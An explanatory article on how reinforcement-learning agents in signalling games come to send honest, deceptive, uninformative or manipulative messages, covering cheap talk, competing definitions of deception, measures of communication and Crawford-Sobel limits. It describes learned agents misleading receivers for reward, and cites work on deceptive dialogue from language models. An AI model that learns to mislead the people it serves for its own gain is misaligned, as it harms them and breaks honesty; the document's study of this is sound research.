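# How learning agents come to send honest, deceptive or uninformative messages

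## How agents learn to send and use messages

Emergent communication is the study of how computer programs that learn by trial and error come to exchange messages. Researchers give two or more of these programs, called agents, a channel for sending symbols and a task that goes better when one agent shares what it knows. The symbols have no meaning at first. After many rounds of practice, one agent may regularly use a particular symbol for a particular fact, and the agent receiving it may have learned to act on it. The researchers don't assign meanings to the symbols or reward honesty itself, and each agent simply repeats what brought it reward. The same training can therefore produce messages that are reliable, misleading or uninformative. The result depends a good deal on whether the agents are rewarded for the same outcomes.

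In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a small game to explain how signals could have conventional meanings, and assumed players who reason their way to a code. Brian Skyrms later replaced the reasoning with natural selection and simple learning, as Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) recount in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. Economists meanwhile studied senders and receivers with different aims (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982), and biologists asked why animals should signal honestly to one another. Amotz Zahavi proposed that a signal must be costly to be honest, and John Maynard Smith formalized this idea in the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one animal may ask another for water. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had learning agents play that game and found that in most cases the donor came to give without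 any signal. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, date the first work on the subject using deep learning, which relies on large neural networks, to 2016 and 2017. Nearly all of that early work used fully cooperative games. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) was an early exception that gave deep learning agents separate interests. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of 181 papers, found that most still used full cooperation and that only one studied pure competition.

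### The sender-receiver game

Suppose a prize is behind the left door or the right door, with equal probability. One agent, the sender, can see where the prize is but cannot open either door. It picks a message from a fixed list, here the symbols X and Y. The other agent, the receiver, sees the symbol but not the prize, and opens a door.

The location of the prize is the state, and the receiver's choice of door is the action. Together they determine a reward for each agent. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) uses σ for the sender's strategy, which gives the probability of each message in each state, and ρ for the receiver's strategy, which gives the probability of each action after each message. Freeborn's players share a single reward u(s, a), for state s and action a. When the agents' interests may differ, each has its own reward function. Neither function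 depends on the message, so a message affects the sender's reward only through the receiver's action.

Neither agent starts with a sensible strategy. Each learns one through reinforcement learning, in which it tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. In a neural network, the strategy is stored in the weights. A common training rule is REINFORCE, which strengthens actions that led to a positive reward and weakens them otherwise (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*). When the messages are separate symbols, each agent learns only from its own reward and treats the other agent as part of its environment. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that its reward is higher for that outcome.

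### How a symbol acquires a meaning

Freeborn explains the process with urns. In the two-door game, the sender has one urn for "prize left" and one for "prize right", each starting with an X ball and a Y ball. The receiver has one urn for X and one for Y, each starting with a ball for the left door and a ball for the right. To choose a message or a door, an agent draws a ball at random from the urn that matches what it has just seen, then puts it back. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver opens the correct door and 0 if not. After a success, each agent adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. After a failure, the urns stay as they were.

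In the first round, each choice has even odds. Suppose the prize is on the left, the sender draws X, and the receiver opens the left door. The sender adds an X ball to its "prize left" urn, and the receiver adds a "left" ball to its X urn. The sender will now send X two times in three when the prize is on the left, and the receiver will open the left door two times in three when it sees X.

That lucky round has also changed the value of Y, which nobody used. If the prize is on the right next time, the receiver will open the right-hand door one time in three after X, but still one time in two after Y. Y is now the better symbol for "right", so it will succeed more often when the prize is on the right and collect more balls. The pair's overall chance of success has risen only from 0.5 to about 0.514, but each further success shifts the odds a little more in the same direction. If this continues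 long enough, the sender always uses X for left and Y for right, and the receiver always opens the matching door.

Mutual information measures how much, on average, seeing the message reduces uncertainty about the state. At the start it is 0 bits, because X is as likely with the prize on the left as on the right. At the end it is 1 bit, exactly enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the first success had paired X with the right door, the agents could have learned the opposite code in the same way, and it would have worked just as well. A proof shows that such learning arrives at one of the two codes in this smallest game. With more states or symbols, it can get stuck using one symbol for several states, according to the review of earlier results in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* (Spike, Stadler and colleagues, 2016).

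Neural networks can learn to communicate about photographs with success at a game as their only teaching signal. In a 2017 experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the sender saw two pictures, say a dog and a car, and knew which one was the target. It sent one symbol, the receiver chose a picture, and both earned a reward if the choice was right. The agents developed a working code. In 2018, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the same game, then showed them blobs of random noise in place of the photographs, and the agents did almost as well. This suggests that the symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual features rather than meanings such as "dog". A learned symbol stands for whatever regularity earned reward in training, and people who read the transcript may guess it wrongly.

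### Cheap talk and babbling

The messages in these games are cheap talk, an economics term for communication that is costless, non-binding and unverifiable. Sending a message does not reduce either agent's reward, a sender that announces a plan can still do something else, and the receiver cannot check the message against the facts before it acts. Cao and colleagues point out that the last two properties leave the agents free to lie.

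Whether a code will last depends on whether it is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The finished code in the two-door game is an equilibrium because both agents earn 1 every round, and a sender that swapped its symbols, or a receiver that swapped its doors, would earn less.

That game also has an equilibrium in which the channel is useless. The sender picks its symbol at random whatever the state, the receiver opens the left door whatever the symbol, and both earn 0.5. The receiver cannot do better by paying attention, because the symbols carry no information, and the sender cannot do better by becoming informative, because the receiver ignores the symbols. Game theorists call this babbling. The same argument holds for every cheap-talk game, however well the agents' interests agree. Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes in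 *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* that a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged to the worse of the available equilibria rather than malfunctioned, and that a wider channel would not help.

Agents that share a reward would both be better off if they stopped babbling, but this need not be true when their rewards differ. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, sort games by how the two agents rank the receiver's possible actions. Interests are fully shared if the rankings agree in every state, and opposed if they are reversed in every state. When interests are opposed, the receiver can use anything useful it learns against the sender. Most games lie between these extremes. For example, the agents may agree in some states but not in others, or agree on the best action but rank the rest differently. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated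 thousands of small games with random payoffs and searched each for an equilibrium in which the receiver acts on informative messages. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with the degree of common interest. A few games had one even when the rankings were fully reversed, so opposed interests do not always rule out informative messages.

### A seller and a buyer

A market with one seller and one buyer shows how partly conflicting interests affect a learned code. Each round the seller has one item, which is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. The seller knows which it is and sends the word "good" or "bad", and the buyer then buys or declines. The seller earns 1 from any sale and 0 otherwise. The buyer earns 1 by buying a good item, loses 1 by buying a bad one, and gets 0 by declining. Their interests therefore conflict only when the item is bad, because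 the seller still gains from a sale but the buyer loses.

A buyer that bought every item unseen would average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 per round, so without information it should decline, and both agents earn 0. If the seller described every item truthfully and the buyer bought only the items described as "good", each would average 0.4 per round, which is more than either earns without information.

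Even if training reaches that honest state, it does not last. The seller earns 1 for describing a good item as "good" and 0 for describing a bad item as "bad". Because learning agents keep trying alternatives, the seller occasionally describes a bad item as "good". The buyer buys it and the seller earns 1, so reinforcement makes that choice more frequent. No reward offsets this, because this buyer never buys an item described as "bad", and the seller drifts toward saying "good" every time.

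A buyer that trusts the word "good" does worse as the seller applies it to more of its bad items. If the seller does this for a fraction q of them, the buyer averages 0.4 − 0.6q per round and the seller averages 0.4 + 0.6q.

| Share of bad items the seller calls "good" | Chance that an item called "good" is good | Buyer's average if it buys on "good" | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
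| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

Up to the third row, the buyer still does no worse by trusting the word "good" than by declining every item. A seller would do well if it could commit to stopping there, but cheap talk is not binding, and at each step one more false "good" sells one more item. In the last row, the seller calls every item "good", so the chance that an item is good is 0.4, the same as before the seller spoke. Buying on "good" now averages −0.2 and declining gives 0, so the buyer's learning pushes it to stop buying, and the word no longer influences its choice.

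In every equilibrium of this game, the buyer declines whichever word it hears. The seller earns the same from any sale, so if the buyer were more likely to buy after one of the two words, the seller would use that word for every item. The word would then carry no information, and the buyer would do better to decline than to act on it and lose 0.2 a round.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran nearly the same game with neural networks. The sender is a professor who recommends students and earns 1 for each one hired. The receiver is a recruiter who earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and a third of the students are strong. Hiring every student would give the recruiter an average of −1/3 per student, while full honesty would give each side 1/3. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract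 Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, give the same figures for their version, where the sender commits to a policy in advance. When Lin and colleagues gave both agents an ordinary learning rule and separate rewards, the recruiter ended up ignoring the letters, the worst outcome for both sides. An honest code did appear under DIAL, a method that passes learning signals from the receiver's network back into the sender's. But DIAL removes the conflict of interest, because it doesn't use the professor's own reward and trains the professor to serve the recruiter.

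The ordinary learners may have reached that outcome by a different route from the one described above, in which honesty gave way to exaggeration and then disbelief. Lin and colleagues point out that early in training, the sender's messages are still mostly random and can quickly destroy the receiver's trust. The same could happen to the seller and buyer. While they are untrained, the word "good" carries no information about the item and each purchase loses the buyer 0.2 on average, so the buyer may learn to decline before the seller has developed an honest or dishonest habit. After that, the seller earns 0 whichever word it sends, so reinforcement cannot favor either word.

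## Informative, honest, deceptive and manipulative messages

When the seller calls every item "good", the word is false for 60% of the items and also carries no information. These are separate failings, because a false message can still be informative. A message is informative if its probability depends on the state, so that a receiver who knows the sender's habits can learn from it. Suppose the agents in the two-door game have settled on X for left and Y for right, and the sender then swaps the symbols. Every message is now false under the original convention, but the mutual information between message and state is still 1 bit. A receiver that notices the swap opens the door that the message didn't originally stand for and finds the prize every time.

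A coin-toss game in *When Less is More* (2025) depends on the same fact. The sender sees the coin, reports heads or tails, and earns a reward only if the receiver guesses wrong. A sender that always lied would lose every round to a receiver that always disbelieved it. If the sender lies at random in a fraction ℓ of rounds, its reports carry 1 − H(ℓ) bits, where H(ℓ) = −ℓ log₂ ℓ − (1 − ℓ) log₂(1 − ℓ) is the uncertainty about whether a given report is a lie. The reports carry 0.53 bits whether the sender lies in 10% or 90% of rounds. The sender can stop the receiver from doing better than chance only by babbling, which here means lying exactly half the time so that its reports carry no information.

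Consistent lies reveal less when there are more possibilities. With three doors, a sender that always named one of the two wrong doors at random would convey 0.58 of a possible 1.58 bits. The receiver could rule out one door but would still have to guess between the other two.

### What "false" can mean

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie by comparing a message's accepted meaning with the actual state. If a message means that the state belongs to a certain set, the message is true when the state is in that set and a lie when it is not. The message is the whole truth only if the actual state is the set's only member. The definition does not depend on the sender's purpose or the receiver's reaction.

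Agents that invent their own code have no accepted meanings to violate, and the researcher supplies labels such as "good" for their messages. Sobel proves that shuffling the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, and the receiver's responses to match, produces another equilibrium with the same results. The sender might be truthful under the researcher's labels in the first equilibrium and lie in every state in the second, although the agents have the same information and payoffs in both.

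A learned signal has an established sense, which is the inference the receiver has learned to draw from it. A message is honest if that inference moves the receiver toward a true belief, and misleading if it moves the receiver toward a false one. The same symbol can do either, depending on the state. For example, suppose a buyer has learned that the seller calls a third of its bad items "good". On hearing "good", the buyer raises its probability that the item is good from 0.40 to 0.67. The message is honest if the item is good, but misleading if the item is bad, because the buyer's probability for the true state has then fallen from 0.60 to 0.33.

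| Share of bad items the seller calls "good" | Information per message (bits) | Buyer's probability that an item called "good" is bad (0.60 before the message) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Each false "good" misleads the buyer less as such messages become more common. In the last row the seller misleads nobody, even if an English speaker would call many of the messages lies. Sobel makes the same point about inflated letters of recommendation, which contain lies but do not deceive if readers expect the exaggeration and discount it.

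The table assumes that the buyer interprets messages according to the seller's current behavior. During training, the buyer's interpretation may be out of date. A buyer that learned the word "good" from an honest seller treats it as certainly true, so the first false "good" misleads it completely. Similarly, when the sender in the two-door game swaps its symbols, they mislead the receiver until it learns the new code, after which they are honest again.

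### Misinformation that benefits the sender

An untrained sender often misleads its receiver because it sends symbols at random. Any definition of deception has to separate this from messages that mislead for a reason. Biologists and some philosophers do this by asking whether the sender benefits. In the best-known formal version, from Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010), deception is misinformation sent systematically that "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver" (quoted in Fallis and Lewis, *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*). This definition doesn't require the sender to have a mind, so it can cover fireflies, bacteria and pairs of urns.

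Skyrms counts a message as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. To decide whether the sender benefits and the receiver suffers, he compares each one's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the state. The seller's false "good" is misinformation by this definition. It also benefits the seller and harms the buyer, who loses 1 on a purchase that a fully informed buyer would have refused.

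Fallis and Lewis agree that deception is misleading someone to one's own benefit, but they argue that the details of Skyrms's definition make it too broad. Their main counterexample is a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the first cup, the probability you assign to a false state (the second cup) has risen, so Skyrms's rule counts the empty cup as misleading even though you have learned something true.

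The counterexample matters because Skyrms's own example of deception has the same form. Fallis and Lewis retell it with imaginary animals. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability, and a male chooses where to mate after seeing her signal. If she is terrestrial or amphibious, she gets 10 and he gets 8 from mating on the beach. Mating on dry land with a terrestrial female, or in the water with an amphibious one, gives him 10 but her only 2. If she is aquatic, both get 10 in the water and nothing elsewhere. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. Skyrms calls the shared signal deceptive, since it sends the male to the beach. But it changes the male's probabilities exactly as in the shell game, and Fallis and Lewis say the females are withholding information.

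They propose instead that a message misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Some messages in the same game still mislead by this definition. Suppose terrestrial females send signal 1 seven times in nine and signal 2 otherwise, and amphibious females do the reverse. When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability the male assigns to her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9. He still does best by going to the beach, and she still earns 10, the most she can get. This code is an equilibrium, so a stable code can include a deceptive message.

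Their second objection is that Skyrms compares the sender's benefit with the wrong alternative. In another of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, more than the 0 it would get from a fully informed receiver. But another available signal misleads no one and earns 12. The signals the sender currently uses in that state earn it 4.5 on average, so under the usual model of natural selection the misleading signal becomes rarer, and it looks like a mistake that selection is removing. For agents trained by reinforcement, a fairly natural fix is to call a message deceptive if it leads the receiver toward a false belief and training strengthened or kept it because misleading the receiver benefited the sender. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, defend a related view, on which deception has the function of causing misinformation. Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that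 deception come at the receiver's expense, since it would exclude white lies and does not help explain why a misleading message persists.

Whether a half-truth or silence counts as deceptive depends on which belief is used for comparison. Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's belief after the message with its belief before. Sobel compares it with the belief that another available message would have produced, so for him the shared "terrestrial or amphibious" signal is deceptive if the female could have revealed her exact type and the male would have understood. Silence can be deceptive on the same grounds. Sobel's rule therefore counts any sender that could say more and doesn't as a deceiver. In a learned code, though, silence is another symbol. If a seller announced its good items and kept quiet about the rest, the buyer would soon learn that silence means a bad item.

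Language models have many facts to choose from, so they can leave facts out in more ways. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) let a seller describe each feature of a house truthfully, describe it falsely or omit it. They measured deception by belief misalignment, the gap between what the buyer ends up believing and the house's real features. This measure matched human judgments of deception better than a count of false statements did.

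Mimicry is harder to classify with any test based on accuracy. A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* imitates the mating signal of *Photinus* females, lures a *Photinus* male and eats him. Once the males' responses fit the actual mix of mates and mimics, the signal only rules out the possibility that neither is there. It raises the probability of a mate and of a predator by the same factor, as in the shell game. Fallis and Lewis accepted the odd conclusion that the mimic no longer deceives. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they instead proposed a new account of what signals mean, on which the male is wrong about something. *Deception as Mimicry* argues more broadly that signalling games and their focus on single deceptive signals suggest the wrong kind of definition of deception.

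### Deception as intention

Philosophers traditionally define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. Requiring intention excludes accidents, as the benefit rule is meant to do. The usual objection is that it also excludes animals and simple machines that have no intentions, even when they reliably mislead others and benefit from it.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines belief and intention for AI agents through behaviour alone, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one strategy over another, so that it would be content with the other strategy if the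 outcome were guaranteed anyway. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it.

Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 if it isn't attacked, and separately earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the opponent attacks only when it sees a retreat, a weak signaller earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it always defends.

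All three conditions hold when the signaller is weak. The opponent holds off as though it had seen a strong signaller, but would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The signaller knows it is weak. If the opponent were certain to hold off, a weak signaller would rather retreat and earn 3, so it defends to prevent the attack.

The functional account gives a different verdict on this game. Both types always defend, so defending carries no information and the opponent's probability that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. A signal that changes no probabilities cannot be misinformation by Skyrms's definition, or misleading by Fallis and Lewis's. Sobel would agree with Ward, because retreating would have revealed the truth to the opponent. The two camps therefore disagree both about minds and about whether an agent can deceive by acting like the majority and leaving a mistaken presumption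 uncorrected.

The weak signaller is bluffing. A bluff need not involve a lie, since a large poker bet, for example, has no literal meaning that could be false. Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive move that the player would not have made if the opponent had known the facts. Pure cheap talk therefore contains no bluffs in his sense, because no message makes the sender worse off once the receiver knows the state, whereas a poker bet or a military defence can.

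Defining intention by behaviour answers the objection about animals and machines, but the definition is hard to apply. Whether the signaller intends the outcome depends on which alternative strategy one compares with, and on what the agent would choose in a game it isn't playing. Sahbane and colleagues could check this because their games were tiny, so they could hold the receiver's strategy fixed and test every possible setting. They warn that the method might become intractable in larger problems. The two accounts agree about the seller's false "good", because the buyer acts on a falsehood and the seller would have no reason to prefer the lie if the sale were guaranteed.

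### Measuring what messages do

Most experiments don't measure deception at all. They ask whether the agents communicate. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that most recent papers answered this by showing that agents earned more reward, or succeeded at more tasks, with a channel than without one. Some papers also computed the mutual information between a message M and some other variable V:

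I(M; V) = Σ p(m, v) log [p(m, v) / (p(m) p(v))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is 0 if the messages and V are unrelated. If V is the state, the formula measures how informative the messages are. If V is the sender's own next action, it measures speaker consistency, which is high when an agent's messages predict what it will do. Neither measure depends on whether other agents respond to the messages.

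Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signaling, where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. One existing measure of listening, which used the other agent's action as V and averaged over many games, can miss a receiver that attends to every message. If the payoffs change every round, the best reply to "I will take action 1" is sometimes action 1 and sometimes action 2, so the message and the reply look unrelated on average.

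To compute their own measure, the causal influence of communication, the experimenter holds a game fixed, gives the listener each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of the listener's actions change. The calculation uses the same formula but treats each game separately, so it still counts responses to a message that depend on the payoffs.

Lowe and colleagues then trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent had two, four or eight actions. Every round had new random payoffs, which both agents could see. The agents, whose interests only partly overlapped, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. By the usual signs, they had learned to communicate. Speaker consistency was 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 in the games with two, four and eight actions, well above the level for random messages, and plots of the two-action game showed one agent clearly announcing its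 next move.

In 89% of test games with two actions, and in nearly all of the larger ones, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. In a second test, the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent, throughout training. The original messages therefore could not have influenced the other agent, yet speaker consistency in the two-action games was still 0.198, compared with 0.202 with a working channel.

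The consistency arose because each agent chose its action and its message from the same internal layers. Those layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for, and the messages reflected that sorting as a by-product. Consistency appeared even when the researchers left the message output untrained, but fell to 0.03 in the two-action games when they gave messages a separate network. Listeners had little reason to use the messages anyway, since the visible payoffs alone predicted the opponent's move about as well as the payoffs and message together.

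A match between an agent's announcements and its actions is therefore weak evidence of communication, and even weaker evidence of honesty. Causal influence is better evidence that another agent is listening, but it does not distinguish honest messages from deceptive ones either. If a seller's false message of "good" leads to a sale, it changes the buyer's action just as much as a true one would. This becomes a practical problem when designers reward agents for influence itself.

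### Manipulation, by either side

Manipulation is defined by gains and losses rather than beliefs. It is information transfer or influence from which one side gains while the other is left worse off than with no communication. A buyer would be manipulated if it kept buying after the seller began calling more than two-thirds of its bad items "good", because it would average less than the 0 it gets by declining everything. A receiver that responds well to the sender's habits cannot be manipulated for long, since it can always ignore the messages.

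Deception can occur without manipulation. Among the imaginary animals, a male who received no signal would choose the water, and he would earn 6.7 on average and the female 4. If amphibious females sometimes send the signal that usually indicates a terrestrial female, he averages 8.7 and she averages 10. The signals sometimes mislead him, but on average he still earns more than if she had sent nothing.

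Martínez makes this point against Skyrms in *Deception as Cooperation*. He constructs a code for the same game that lies halfway between the best equilibrium for the sender and the best for the receiver. Some of its signals are still deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and the one Martínez examines most closely is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's stricter test. He concludes that we should judge manipulation by the whole code, and adds that receivers can manipulate senders too. The halfway code is not an equilibrium, so self-interested learners would have no particular reason to keep using it, but his argument about how to judge manipulation still holds.

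In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) produced a case of the receiver exploiting the sender. In their game, the sender sees its own target, a random angle on a circle, and sends a message. The receiver then picks an angle without seeing either target. The receiver's target lies b degrees from the sender's, and each agent's loss is the distance between the chosen angle and its own target. With no communication, each loses 90° on average. At b = 0° the agents want the same angle, and at b = 180° one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

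With messages drawn from a fixed list, agents with partly opposed interests learned to share some information. The researchers then let the sender transmit a number instead, drawn from a bell curve whose mean and variance its network controlled. Communication improved, as measured by the sum of the two agents' losses. But when the agents' targets were b = 120° or b = 150° apart, the receiver in the best runs landed almost on its own target, while the sender's loss was usually close to b, well above the 90° it would have averaged with no channel. The receiver was inferring the sender's target from the number, against the sender's interest. The messages were still informative and even honest, since neither agent had a false belief.

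A sender in this game can always protect itself by sending noise, which would bring its expected loss back to 90°. These senders didn't, which suggests that they learned poorly, and an appendix to the paper supports this. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the network learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance, the losses were fairly even at b = 120° and manipulation became much rarer. The experiment shows that exploitation can be counted as communication under the usual scores, but it is not good evidence that numerical messages favour the receiver in general.

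The researchers propose testing whether both agents gain from the exchange. On the circle, this means each must lose less than 90°. Exploited senders fail the test at biases of 120° and 150°, but the test is lenient when the bias, b, is small. At b = 60°, a receiver that hits its own target exactly leaves the sender with a loss of 60°, which is still better than no communication. The researchers therefore also compare each agent's loss with b, the loss of a fully exploited agent.

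For choosing among training runs they suggest adding the squares of the two losses. The plain sum cannot show who is winning, because it equals b wherever the receiver lands on the shorter arc between the targets. Write T for the sender's target and a for the receiver's choice. The sum of squares is then

(T − a)² + (T + b − a)² = 2(T + b/2 − a)² + b²/2

which is smallest when a = T + b/2, halfway between the two targets. At b = 120° an even split scores 60² + 60² = 7,200, and full exploitation of the sender scores 0² + 120² = 14,400. No communication, with a loss of 90° each, scores 16,200, so the metric still ranks exploitation above silence at this bias. Noukhovitch and colleagues call it a heuristic and advise checking separately that both agents gain.

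## How much conflict of interest informative messages survive

In the circle game, a single number, the bias b, measures the conflict of interest, so the researchers can raise it a little at a time and see how much information the messages still carry. The approach comes from economics, where Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can credibly tell a receiver whose wishes differ from its own. They assumed players who already understand each other's strategies, so their result gives a benchmark for agents that have to learn.

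### The Crawford-Sobel model

In the most common version of the model, the state s is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The sender sees s and sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then chooses a number a. The receiver loses (a − s)² and the sender loses (a − s − b)², so the receiver wants a to equal s and the sender wants it to be higher by b. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, use the model for an employee who knows the circumstances of a project and a manager who decides how ambitious to make it. The employee prefers a more ambitious project than the manager does, because the skills it teaches would also be useful in another job.

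Suppose b is 0.05 and the sender reports the exact state. If the receiver takes the reports at face value, a sender that sees 0.40 does better by reporting 0.45. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.05 from every report, the sender does better by reporting 0.50. In any code that reveals the exact state, the sender can gain by sending the message for a slightly higher state.

A code can last only if the sender cannot exaggerate slightly. Suppose the sender has two messages, "low" for states below 0.5 and "high" for the rest. A receiver that knows only which half the state is in does best to choose the middle of that half, 0.25 or 0.75. A sender that sees 0.10 wants the receiver to choose 0.15 and has no reason to say "high", because 0.75 would be far too high. But a sender that sees 0.48 wants 0.53, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it says "high", as it does for every state above 0.45.

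Once the receiver learns that "high" now begins at 0.45, it lowers its replies to 0.225 and 0.725. The sender then says "high" for every state above 0.425, the receiver adjusts again, and the boundary keeps falling by smaller and smaller steps until it reaches 0.4, where the replies are 0.2 and 0.7. A sender that sees exactly 0.4 wants 0.45, which is halfway between the two replies, so it has no reason to prefer either message and the code is an equilibrium.

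Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, applies the same test to codes with more intervals. Let x, y and z be three successive boundaries. The receiver replies to the two intervals between them with their midpoints, (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2. A sender that sees y wants y + b, and it is indifferent only if that is halfway between the two replies:

y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Rearranging this gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

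Each interval must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it, so messages are most precise about low states and vaguest about high states, which the sender has an incentive to claim.

These growing intervals have to fit between 0 and 1. If there are n of them and the first has length L, the lengths add up to nL + 2bn(n − 1), which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, a code with n intervals is possible only if

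2bn(n − 1) < 1

| Number of intervals | Bias must be below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.0056 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. Detailed messages require very close agreement. An equilibrium with ten intervals is possible only if the sender's and receiver's preferred actions differ by less than 0.6% of the whole range.

At b = 0.05, the condition allows three intervals, which give 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, but not four, which give 1.2.

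| States that share a message | Length | Receiver's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A sender that sees 0.40 still wants 0.45, but its choices are now 0.300 and 0.733. The lower one is closer, so it sends the middle message, which is the correct one.

Kishishita and Tsujita give the receiver's average loss in such a code, with n intervals and bias b, as 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. With three intervals and a bias of 0.05, this is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 under babbling, so three vague messages remove about four-fifths of the loss. The sender's average loss is always b² higher than the receiver's (0.0025 here), so the sender gains just as much from the messages.

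If the sender could commit to reporting every state exactly, its average loss would fall from about 0.018 with three intervals to 0.0025. Like the seller, it can't commit, because cheap talk is not binding.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions. They also showed that, under further conditions, both agents prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if the sender has not yet seen the state. If the agents play that equilibrium, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that interval equilibria exist and gave a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

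The condition sets only the maximum number of intervals. At b = 0.05, the two-interval code and babbling are also equilibria, and the theory doesn't explain how agents that start with meaningless symbols would reach the three-interval code, which is the best of the three.

### Two simple learners

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained agents not much more complicated than the urns in the two-door game. Their game has six states (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), six messages and eleven possible actions. The sender keeps an estimate of the reward from each message in each state, and the receiver keeps an estimate of the reward from each action after each message. Each agent usually picks the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, less often as training goes on. After each round, it moves the estimate for the option it used a tenth of the way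 toward the reward it received.

The agents have no memory of individual rounds, so the receiver can't punish a sender for a past lie. Condorelli and Furlan chose this design to represent a large population whose members meet anonymously, rather than two partners who could build up trust.

The simulations covered 101 levels of bias, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.005, with 1,000 independent runs at each. Every run settled, typically in fewer than a million rounds, and most settled on an equilibrium. The exceptions were concentrated near the biases where the set of equilibria changes, and even there the agents lost very little by not playing their best replies.

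With only six states, the limits differ from those in the continuous model. The smallest exaggeration raises the receiver's action by 0.2, which is too much for a sender whose bias is below 0.1. A separate message for every state is therefore an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1. At higher biases, one can check the interval condition by hand for each way of dividing the six states. In the table below, "1-2-3" means that the lowest state has its own message, the next two share one and the top three share another. A message that revealed the exact state would carry 2.58 bits.

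| Bias | Interval codes that are equilibria | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 1-2-3, 2-4, 1-5, babbling | 1.46, 0.92, 0.65, 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 2-4, 1-5, babbling | 0.92, 0.65, 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1-5, babbling | 0.65, 0 |
| Above 0.30 | babbling | 0 |

As the bias b grows, the last informative code to survive separates state 0 from all other states. The receiver replies with either 0 or 0.6. A sender that sees state 0 wants the reply to be b, which is closer to 0 than to 0.6 until the bias reaches 0.3.

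Condorelli and Furlan found that the mutual information between state and message fell steadily as the bias rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the mutual information matched that of either the best equilibrium or the second-best. The agents tended to switch to the second-best when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two, shortly before the better one ceased to be an equilibrium. Above 0.3, where the only equilibrium is babbling, the messages became uninformative.

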